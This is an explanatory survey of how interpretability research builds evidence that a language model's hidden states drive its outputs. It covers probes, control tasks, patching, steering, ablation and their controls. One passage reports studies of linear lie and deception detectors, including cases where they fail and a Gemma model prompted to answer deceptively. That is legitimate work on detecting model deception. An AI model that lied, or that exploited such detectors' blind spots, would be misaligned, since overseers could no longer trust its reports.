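# Levels of evidence that a hidden-state signal in a neural network drives its actions

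## What it means for a hidden state to drive an action

A hidden state, also called an activation, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these internal computations, have been able to read a lot of information from these numbers, both about the situation a text describes and about what the network will output next. Finding this information is often fairly easy. It is harder to show that the network relies on it, and harder still to show that the network has a general rule for updating it when the situation changes. Each of these claims needs its own experiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that papers in the field often use causal language for results that show only correlation.

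A language model reads a text in which a container is green and someone fills it with red, then with blue. The text ends by asking for the colour, and the model answers "blue". *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (Yang, 2026) uses this example to explain the difference between a network that holds the right colour and one that holds a rule for changing colours.

### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

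A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector, called a hidden state, at every token position. Each hidden state therefore belongs to a particular layer and position. Qwen3-4B, the small open model on which Yang ran the container task, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 720 hidden states. Researchers often study the last position of the prompt because the model computes its next token from there.

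Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ roughly as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. The running total is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a helpful picture with two axes: information flows upwards through the layers at one position, and sideways from earlier positions to later ones. In the container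 text the word "blue" comes several tokens before the end, so attention must carry something about it sideways before the last position can yield the answer.

Although each layer adds its output to the hidden state, adding a vector $v$ at layer 10 need not shift the hidden state at layer 30 by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$, because every layer in between recomputes its output nonlinearly from the altered input. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that methods that edit the residual stream by addition must be justified by their results, since the architecture doesn't guarantee that they work.

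### Directions, lengths and maps

A vector of two numbers is a point on graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Pythagoras' theorem gives its length, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5. The same rule works for 2,560 numbers, with more terms under the square root. The distance between two hidden states is the length of their difference, and the size of an edit is the length of the vector it adds.

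Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for colour (−2 for red, 0 for green, 2 for blue) and the second for the container (3 for a cup, 5 for a jar). A green cup would then be (0, 3). The direction "towards blue" is (1, 0). To measure how far a hidden state lies along this direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the results, which here gives the colour number. A linear probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from hidden states. It does much the same calculation, using weights set by training.

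Adding (2, 0) to the green cup, (0, 3), gives (2, 3), a blue cup. Adding the same arrow to a red jar, (−2, 5), gives (0, 5), a green jar. No single arrow can represent "fill with blue", because the arrow needed depends on the starting colour.

An affine map gets round this. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$A(h) = Wh + b$$

In the toy case, $W$ sets the first number to zero and keeps the second, and $b$ is (2, 0), so the function turns every container blue without changing which container it is. A function like this, fitted for one event such as "fill with blue", is called an action map.

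The entries of a real hidden state have no labels. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual entries, so a colour direction, if one exists, may span thousands of them. They also list concepts that no straight direction describes well.

A full affine map for Qwen3-4B has about 6.6 million adjustable numbers, but Yang had only 500 before-and-after pairs per action to fit it with. A map with that much freedom can reproduce all 500 pairs exactly and still fail on a new one. Researchers therefore fit the map on training data, choose its settings (such as how flexible to make it) on validation data, and score it on test data used in neither step. Yang put containers A to D in the training set, E in the validation set, and F and G in the test set. F and G are held-out sources, meaning starting points that were not used in fitting. All five container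 states (four colours and "empty") appear in every set, so a good test score would be evidence about new containers but not about new colours. Careful researchers also set a gate, which is a pass mark they choose before running the test.

### Two meanings of "action"

Papers in this area use the word "action" in two different senses. The first is an action choice, the output that an agent selects, such as a move in a game or a call to an external tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) study the choice of whether to call a tool, and look for it in the hidden state just before the model begins to reason in text. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies which of several tools the model will call, and builds one vector for each tool.

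A world action is an event that changes the situation the network has to track. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a text in which "you" pick up a key. The chest that held the key is now empty, although the text never states this. The paper also uses instructions to drain, pour and mix beakers of coloured liquid, and the container task is based on those. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses an even simpler problem, in which objects swap places repeatedly and the model must give their final order.

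The container text includes both world actions ("fill with red" and "fill with blue") and an action choice (the answer "blue"). A software agent's work also includes both, since the agent may choose to delete a file and must then keep track of the fact that the file is gone. A direction that flips the decision to delete is evidence about the decision, but not evidence that the network has a rule for what deletion does to a folder. Readers can easily confuse results about world actions with results about action choices, because both lines of research use probes, directions and edits to hidden states.

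### Five questions about one container

To test whether blue can be read from the hidden state, the researcher trains a probe on hidden states from many container texts and checks its predictions on texts outside the training set. If the predictions are accurate, the researcher can claim that information about the colour is available at that layer and position, but the network may not use it. In this particular text, the probe may also be responding to the recent word "blue" rather than to the state of the container.

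Researchers commonly test whether a signal affects the answer by editing it in one of two ways. In patching, they copy part of a hidden state from a donor run, say one where the container ended up green, into the matching place in a recipient run, where it ended up blue. In steering, they add a chosen direction, scaled by a strength, to the hidden state while the network runs. Either edit needs a matched control, which is an edit of the same size or form that lacks the content under test, because a large enough edit in any direction can change the answer. If the real edit turns "blue" into "green" and the control does not, the result supports the claim that the edited signal can affect the output in this prompt, but leaves open whether it would do so in others.

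*Does the edit work in another prompt?* Suppose the donor text describes a blue cup, and the recipient text, in different words, describes a jar that ended up yellow. If the patch makes the model call the jar blue, and a patch from a donor that differs only in colour does not, we can claim that the signal has content that keeps its effect when the context changes. The test doesn't show how the network arrived at blue.

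A "fill with blue" map has closure if it accurately predicts hidden states for containers that were not used to fit it. To test this, the researcher applies the map to a held-out container's hidden state from before the filling and compares the result with the hidden state the network itself computes after the filling. On the container task, Yang measures closeness as the size of the error divided by the distance the hidden state actually moved, so a map that does nothing scores exactly 1 and a perfect map scores 0. The comparison uses the whole vector because a predicted vector can decode as blue and still lie far from the state the network reaches. If the two states are close, the researcher can claim that filling a container with blue changes hidden states in a regular way, which the map captures beyond the cases used to fit it. Closure does not guarantee that a second map applied after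 the first will also be accurate, because the second map has to start from the first map's output, including its errors, rather than from a hidden state the network produced.

A composition test checks whether the red and blue maps can be chained. It applies the red map to the held-out green container, applies the blue map to the result, and compares the endpoint with the network's own hidden state after both fillings. A match supports the claim that the maps act as operations that can be reused in sequence, at least for the sequences tested. In the container example, blue overwrites red, so the final vector could decode as blue even if the red map were worthless. Yang therefore also scores the last map on its own, as a baseline that the full chain should beat.

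Even a perfect chain only describes how hidden states move, so we have to edit those states to find out whether the model's answer depends on that movement.

### Published orderings of the evidence

Others have sorted the evidence similarly. Joshi and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened on the same input with a different activation). They argue that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own answers, is stricter. It argues that even several progressively stronger kinds of evidence can together fail to show that a model uses a variable, because each has an explanation that does not involve that variable.

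Three orderings from 2026 are most relevant to the container. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ranks four levels of evidence about attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The lowest level is necessity, which means that removing the head damages the behaviour. The second is decodability. The third is same-prompt repair, in which the researcher removes the head's output, puts the original back, and checks whether the behaviour recovers. The highest is cross-prompt transfer. Repair is a weaker test than the editing question above, since it only restores the original output and never pushes the answer towards anything new. Quirke opens with a head that passes the first three levels and fails the fourth.

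Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, starts a step earlier, with whether the model can do the task. The next steps are decodability, causal effect and transfer, though Shan warns that "progression is not automatic". Transfer here means carrying the difference between two operations, such as "next" and "previous", from numbers to letters. Neither ordering includes a test of a fitted map.

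Yang starts with decodability, then divides the remaining evidence into two independent branches instead of a single sequence. One branch is causal use, which researchers test by editing the hidden state. The other is closure, which they test with maps on held-out sources and then with chains.

| Question | Quirke | Shan | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model do the task? | assumed | behaviour | condition for claims about the model |
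| Does removing a part do damage? | necessity | – | – |
| Can blue be read? | decodability | decodability | shared starting point |
| Does an edit change the answer? | same-prompt repair (weaker) | causal effect | causal-use branch |
| Does the edit work elsewhere? | cross-prompt transfer | transfer | – |
| Does one map fit unseen containers? | – | – | closure branch |
| Do the maps chain? | – | – | closure branch |

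The fork suits the container example better than a ladder because a layer can succeed on one branch and fail on the other. In Yang's experiments, earlier layers gave better one-step maps, but editing them had no detectable effect on the answer. Edits at later layers changed the answer, but the maps there did not meet the criterion for success. On a strict ladder, the early layers would have failed the editing test, and nobody would have gone on to fit a map to them. Yang reserves the strongest description, a "causally faithful reusable operator", for a case where both branches succeed at the same place in a model that can do the task. In the container example, a "fill with blue" rule would have to work on new containers and chain with other fillings, and the answer would have to depend on the hidden states the rule describes.

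## Decoding studies and what they show

In a decoding study, researchers try to predict a fact, such as the colour of a container, from a network's hidden states alone. They usually use a linear probe, and the method is much the same whether the fact is a colour, a tool call or a position in a grid world.

### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher runs the network on many texts, saves the hidden state at one layer and position from each run, and records the correct label next to it. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. For a yes-or-no label such as "is the container blue?", the probe computes

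$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. Here $w \cdot h$ is the sum of products described earlier, and the rest of the formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ can serve as the probability of "yes". In the toy case with two numbers per hidden state, weights of (3, 0) and $b = -3$ give a probability of about 0.95 for a blue cup at (2, 3) and 0.05 for a green cup at (0, 3).

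Training adjusts the weights so that $p$ rises for hidden states labelled "yes" and falls for the others. To distinguish five possible states, the probe uses five sets of weights and picks the state with the highest score. On Qwen3-4B, this probe has about 12,800 adjustable numbers, enough to fit a lot of noise, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict what a user's request requires, such as whether fulfilling it would change something in the outside world. They trained on 1,600 requests, used 160 others to pick the best layer, and tested on 920 more. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for changes to the world worked best at layer 16 of 32 and classified 99.2% of the test requests correctly.

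A probe's accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and patched each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which patches would produce the right answer. On Llama 3.1 8B only 17% did, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate. They report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Their probes averaged 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. They also kept all the states from each question together in either the training or the test data, because states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other and splitting them would leak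 information between the two sets.

A high score on new texts shows only that the information is available to the probe. The researcher fits the probe after the network is trained, and the network's later layers need not compute the same weighted sum. A sufficiently powerful probe could even work out the label itself. For example, the words of a container text determine the final colour. If a hidden state preserved all the words, a large enough probe could learn to follow the fillings and report the colour, even if the network had never tracked it.

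### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimated how well a probe can do by memorising. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might have tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

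They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model with two main layers. The table gives some of their results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

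The linear probe and the large MLP are practically tied on the real task, but the MLP also learned 92.8% of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP to 10 units lowered its real accuracy by a tenth of a point and restored a good deal of selectivity. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

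*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained network with a random one, so it must depend on the hidden states too. These problems make selectivity a poor measure of how much a network has learned, though it is still a useful check on memorisation.

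On Qwen3-4B, Yang's probe for the state of the container scored 82.9% at layer 28, and the control with random labels scored 20.8%. Guessing among the five possible states gives 20%, so the control was about at chance. The probe beat the control by 62 points, which is too large a gap for a flexible fitting procedure to explain.

The probe may still be responding to something that merely accompanies the colour. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which seems too strong. If the last colour word in a text usually matches the container's colour, a probe that responds only to that word will do well on the real labels and fail on random ones, so ruling this out takes a different kind of control.

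### Position, length and wording

In the patching experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas, hidden states from early in the reasoning were more likely to produce the right answer, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To measure this effect, they gave each position a random label, the same for all questions, and trained a control probe on those labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control reached an AUROC of 0.615 and the real probe reached 0.836, a difference (selectivity) of 0.221. They also shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but scrambles which questions succeed. That control reached 0.552. Position can be decoded from these states, but it accounts for a small part of the probe's performance.

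Researchers can also train a classifier on the suspected cue alone, without hidden states. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) does this for probes that predict what kind of step a passage of reasoning contains, such as arithmetic or recalling a fact. On Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the passage's position in the text had an AUROC of 0.718, one given only its words reached 0.849, and the hidden-state probe reached 0.937. The hidden states do improve prediction, but the improvement should be measured from 0.849 rather than from chance, which is 0.5. For one kind of step, breaking a problem into parts, the words-only classifier did slightly better than the probe on one of the two measures, because models use stock phrases for it.

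In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems (abduction means choosing the best explanation) taken from three separate benchmarks. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32. They then subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear formula could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

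The conclusion that the probe detected only format goes further than the experiment allows. Each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the source and the label are the same variable, and removing one would remove the other whether or not the network distinguishes kinds of reasoning. The experiment shows that a dataset built this way can't support a claim about reasoning, however high the probe scores.

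### When the surface cue is wrong

Test cases where the cue and the true label disagree are better. Yang used container texts in which the last colour or state word was not the container's current state, as could happen if a text ended by mentioning a different container. At layer 4, the probe scored 26.8%, 26.2% and 23.7% on three versions of the dataset, against 19.2%, 21.9% and 18.4% for shuffled labels. Scores were only 4 to 8 points higher with the real labels, and Yang's threshold was 80%.

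These numbers are little evidence that layer 4 holds the true state in a form a linear probe can use. But a probe that repeated the last state word would get every one of these cases wrong, so that doesn't explain the numbers well either. They also aren't directly comparable with the 82.9% at layer 28, which covers the held-out texts in general and not only the conflict cases. Yang leaves the role of wording at layer 4 unresolved. This matters for later results because Yang's one-step maps fitted best in the early layers, where they may describe the effect of recent words instead of a change in the container.

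Some probes pass a conflict test. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user mentions a report called "Current Stock", gives the number of cables it lists, and then asks for that number. The title suggests that the answer requires looking up live inventory, but it is already in the request. Probes on four models beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points.

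Published lie detectors have done worse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception on three datasets, in each of which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the instruction is to give the sum 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks whether answers follow instructions will therefore mark the wrong answer as the honest one. In the other two datasets, truth conflicts with how likely the model was to give an answer and with the beliefs of a character it was playing, respectively. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. Since all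 nine probes were linear, what a probe tracks seems to depend heavily on its training data.

### The final answer or the next word

When a model reasons in text, a probe trained to predict its final answer may instead be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates. The model often mentions a wrong candidate before the right one. Han and colleagues took the hidden state just before the first such mention and trained two probes on it, one for the name about to appear and one for the final answer. They used only runs that ended in the correct answer, so the two labels always differed.

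The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. The first baseline is higher because a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct answer would have one fewer candidate to guess from. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

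They also tracked the final-answer probe through the model's conclusion. The probe scored 18.2%, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model wrote its answer. Its score rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only that last position could easily take the 85.7% as evidence of a decision, but a signal for the next word would produce the same score.

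To test what these signals do, Han and colleagues first steered the hidden state at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. As a check on the method, they also steered at the point where the model writes its final answer, and this changed the answer in none of 400 cases. They judged the experiment uninterpretable, which seems right, because if steering doesn't change the answer even there, we can't use it to learn whether the signal matters elsewhere.

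They then tried a state swap, a form of patching within a single text. They replaced the whole layer-20 hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped runs and 0.3% of the untouched ones.

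The 70% is not very surprising, since the full hidden state just before a name has to contain the information the later layers need to produce it. The small change in the final answer is more informative, because it shows that the model could be made to name a different candidate along the way without reaching a different conclusion. A probe that tracked the upcoming name would therefore have been a poor guide to the decision. However, the swap was exploratory, and Han and colleagues had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

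The pattern reversed in another setting. On multiple-choice exam questions with Qwen3-8B, probes could read both the final answer and the next option, but at layer 22 they read the final answer 63 points above its baseline and the next option only 23 points above its own. The final answer was already readable at 40 points above baseline before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was tracking the answer the model would give rather than the correct one. The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, and an attempt to separate these factors failed. For now, calling something a decision probe requires training the competing probe in the same setting.

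### Taking a truth probe apart

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, its weights may be a poor guide to which parts of the hidden state matter. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and looked at whether it answered "True" or "False". At layer 20, a truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

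They broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active in this hidden state. The autoencoder here had 16,384 features, most of them at zero for any given input. The probe's score then splits into one contribution per feature:

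$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

One way to choose important features is by geometry, taking those with the largest $|w \cdot d_i|$. This ignores how active each feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes only 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues combined geometry with activation statistics by training a mask to pick the features that account for most of the probe's score across the dataset. They also ranked features by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them, and formed a shared set from features that ranked high on both geometry and sensitivity.

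Ablating a feature meant subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state and letting the model continue. The table shows how often removing 16 features at a time flipped the answer, and how far it moved the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with activation statistics | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared set | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by the probe's geometry | 6.1% | 0.16 |
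| Chosen by sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the output. The features most aligned with it account for only about a third of that effect. The size of the removal doesn't explain the difference, because removing the geometric set took away 13.9% of the hidden state's length, while removing the shared set took away 5.7%.

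The table shows a less clean split between what a probe detects and what drives the model than the paper's title suggests. The features chosen with activation statistics changed both the probe's output and the model's answers the most. Judging a feature's importance by the probe's weights did not work. Those weights can also be unstable. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a different probe, using logistic regression with various penalties on large weights, its training accuracy stayed at 98% or more, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties.

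The shared features push the model towards saying "True", so the flips also had little to do with honesty. In a separate run on 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the percentages may not hold for others.

### What a probe's success or failure supports

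We can claim from Yang's result at layer 28 that the hidden state at the last token of these container texts carries information about the container's state, and that a probe can recover this information far better than it can recover random labels. The claim should include the layer, position, type of text and controls. The result is a good reason to try editing that layer, but it doesn't show what the edit will do.

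A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing from the hidden state. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may be present in a form that a linear probe can't reach. Mehrafarin and Konstas may have found an example. On questions about cause and blame, their probe for successful patches was close to chance on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.52. Yet when they built a separate direction for each question from its own successful and failed states, and turned the model's hidden state to point that way, the model's accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. This method can't be used to solve new questions, because building the directions requires the correct answers. But the result suggests that the states differed in a way that affected the output, and that no single direction captured the difference across questions.

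Sometimes a probe fails to train. In a follow-up by Han and colleagues, some probes for the next name finished training with a higher error than they started with. The researchers declined to compute accuracies for these probes, writing that "a probe that does not train is not a null".

A probe's failure to find a signal is more informative if researchers test whether it can detect one they add themselves. In the original puzzle experiment, Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct candidate to the hidden states, at a tenth of full strength, and retrained the final-answer probe. Its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.7%, so it would probably have detected a natural signal of that form and strength. It could still have missed a weaker signal or one stored along a different direction.

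## Intervention methods, their controls and their limits

A probe can read the container's state from layer 28 of Qwen3-4B, but the model's answer may depend on something else. To find out, researchers change the hidden state partway through a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and check whether the output changes.

### Four kinds of edit

Let $h$ be the hidden state in the run that the researcher edits, $h_d$ the matching hidden state from a donor run, and $v$ a direction of length 1. In the toy hidden states from earlier, the first number represents colour and the second represents container. Suppose $h$ is (−2, 3), a red cup, $h_d$ is (2, 5), a blue jar, and $v$ is (1, 0), the colour direction.

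| Edit | New hidden state | Result for the red cup |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | (0, 3), a green cup |
| Patching | $h_d$ | (2, 5), a blue jar |
| Steering, with $\alpha = 4$ | $h + \alpha v$ | (2, 3), a blue cup |
| Subspace swap | $h + (v \cdot h_d - v \cdot h)\,v$ | (2, 3), a blue cup |

Ablation sets the hidden state's component along $v$ to zero. Here that produces a green cup rather than a colourless one, because zero happens to represent green. Researchers also ablate whole parts of the network, such as attention heads, by setting their output to zero or to its average over many texts.

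Steering and swapping give the same result for the red cup but not for cups of other colours. Adding 4 to a green cup gives (4, 3), which is further along the colour direction than any real colour. The swap always sets the recipient's colour value to the donor's, 2, and changes nothing else, so the cup stays a cup. If the subspace has several directions at right angles to one another, the swap adds one such term for each.

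### Two early experiments

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, relies on the grammatical information that probes can find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT's output layer still predicted the right word. It was right 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

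| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The part-of-speech result is the clearest positive one, since removing those directions lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 44 points more than removing random ones. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the experiment removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing almost any 738 would ruin the predictions. In the best-known result, shown in the last row, a probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (always guessing the most common label gives 59%), yet removing this information did not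 lower BERT's prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues edited only the final layer in this test, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the same information lowered accuracy by about half a point more than the random control did.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, edited a richer signal, a network's representation of the state of a board game. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, only on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. The network learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%, and a nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

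To flip a disc in the hidden state, they used gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights, on the hidden state itself:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the intended board, and each step moves $h$ in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, because it could still use unedited information from earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

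The experiment compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong predictions and missed moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it cut them from 2.59 to 0.06. Both baselines used no edit rather than a random edit of equal size. This seems a minor weakness, since a random edit would almost never produce the correct list of legal moves for a particular board.

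Li and colleagues had found only a nonlinear representation of the board, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found a linear one in the same network (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Yuan and Søgaard extended the probing to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the board layout (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

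### Measuring the effect of an edit

Counting changed answers misses edits that shift the probabilities without changing the top answer. Researchers therefore often use the log-probability margin between two answers:

$$M = \log P(\text{target answer}) - \log P(\text{original answer})$$

The margin is negative when the model prefers its original answer and positive when it prefers the target. To compare results across prompts, they divide the shift in the margin by the largest shift they would expect:

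$$R = \frac{M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{unedited}}}{M_{\text{target}} - M_{\text{unedited}}}$$

Suppose the container is blue and the edit is meant to make the model answer "green". The margin is −3 in the unedited run, +5 in a run where the container is green, and +1 after the edit. The edit moved the margin by 4 out of a possible 8, so the normalised recovery is 4/8, or 0.5.

This edit also changed the answer, because +1 is positive. With margins of −5, +3 and −1, the recovery would still be 0.5 but the model would answer "blue", so both the recovery and whether the answer changed are worth reporting. Recovery can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that an edit may overshoot the target or push the model the wrong way.

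*Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) normalises success rates in the same way, as $(F - B)/(C - B)$, where $F$ is the edit's success rate, $B$ is a baseline rate and $C$ is a reference rate, the highest the edit could be expected to reach. In one test the edit's success rate was 99%, but the baseline was already 94.5%, so the normalised score was only 0.82.

### What the controls rule out

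A recovery of 0.5 does not show what caused it. Each control below keeps some features of the edit and removes another.

| Control | What to conclude if it works as well as the real edit |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of that size might do |
| Wrong-state edit, such as one towards yellow when the target is green | The effect does not depend on the particular state |
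| Donor with the same answer but a different computation | The patch may carry the answer rather than the computation |
| Donor with the same computation in a different wording | The patch moves general context rather than changing the computation |
| Self-patch, which puts back the run's own hidden state | The editing code itself alters the run |

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) use the random control in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly, on a task that requires following a chain of relations between entities. At one step of the chain, they replaced the hidden states for a relation with later ones, taken from after the network had finished using that relation. Accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding a direction they had estimated at other steps brought accuracy back to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same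 length left it at 9.4%.

Random directions are a weak control because, in a space of 2,560 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that matters. The typical cosine similarity is about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A wrong-state edit is a stronger control because it is a kind of change that occurs in the network's normal operation. In Shan's experiment with operations such as "next" and "previous", the real edit had an average recovery of 0.55 and random directions about 0.03, but edits for the wrong operation reached 0.29, so roughly half of the effect did not depend on choosing the right operation. Shan also ran 1,344 edits that should do nothing, half of them self-patches, and every one had an effect of exactly zero.

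Donor controls matter most when the claim is about a computation. Quirke patched an attention head's output from a prompt that adds times into one that subtracts them, and the log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209. A donor with the same computation as the recipient raised it by 1.338, so the first increase does not by itself show that the patch transferred addition. Both patches seem to have transferred something general about the prompt. A same-answer control would pair prompts such as "5 + 2" and "9 − 2", which share an answer but not an operation.

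### Swapping a whole hidden state

Patching the entire hidden state just before the model answers will almost certainly change the output, as with the name swaps by Han and colleagues. Yang's layer-by-layer patching of whole hidden states has the same problem in the late layers.

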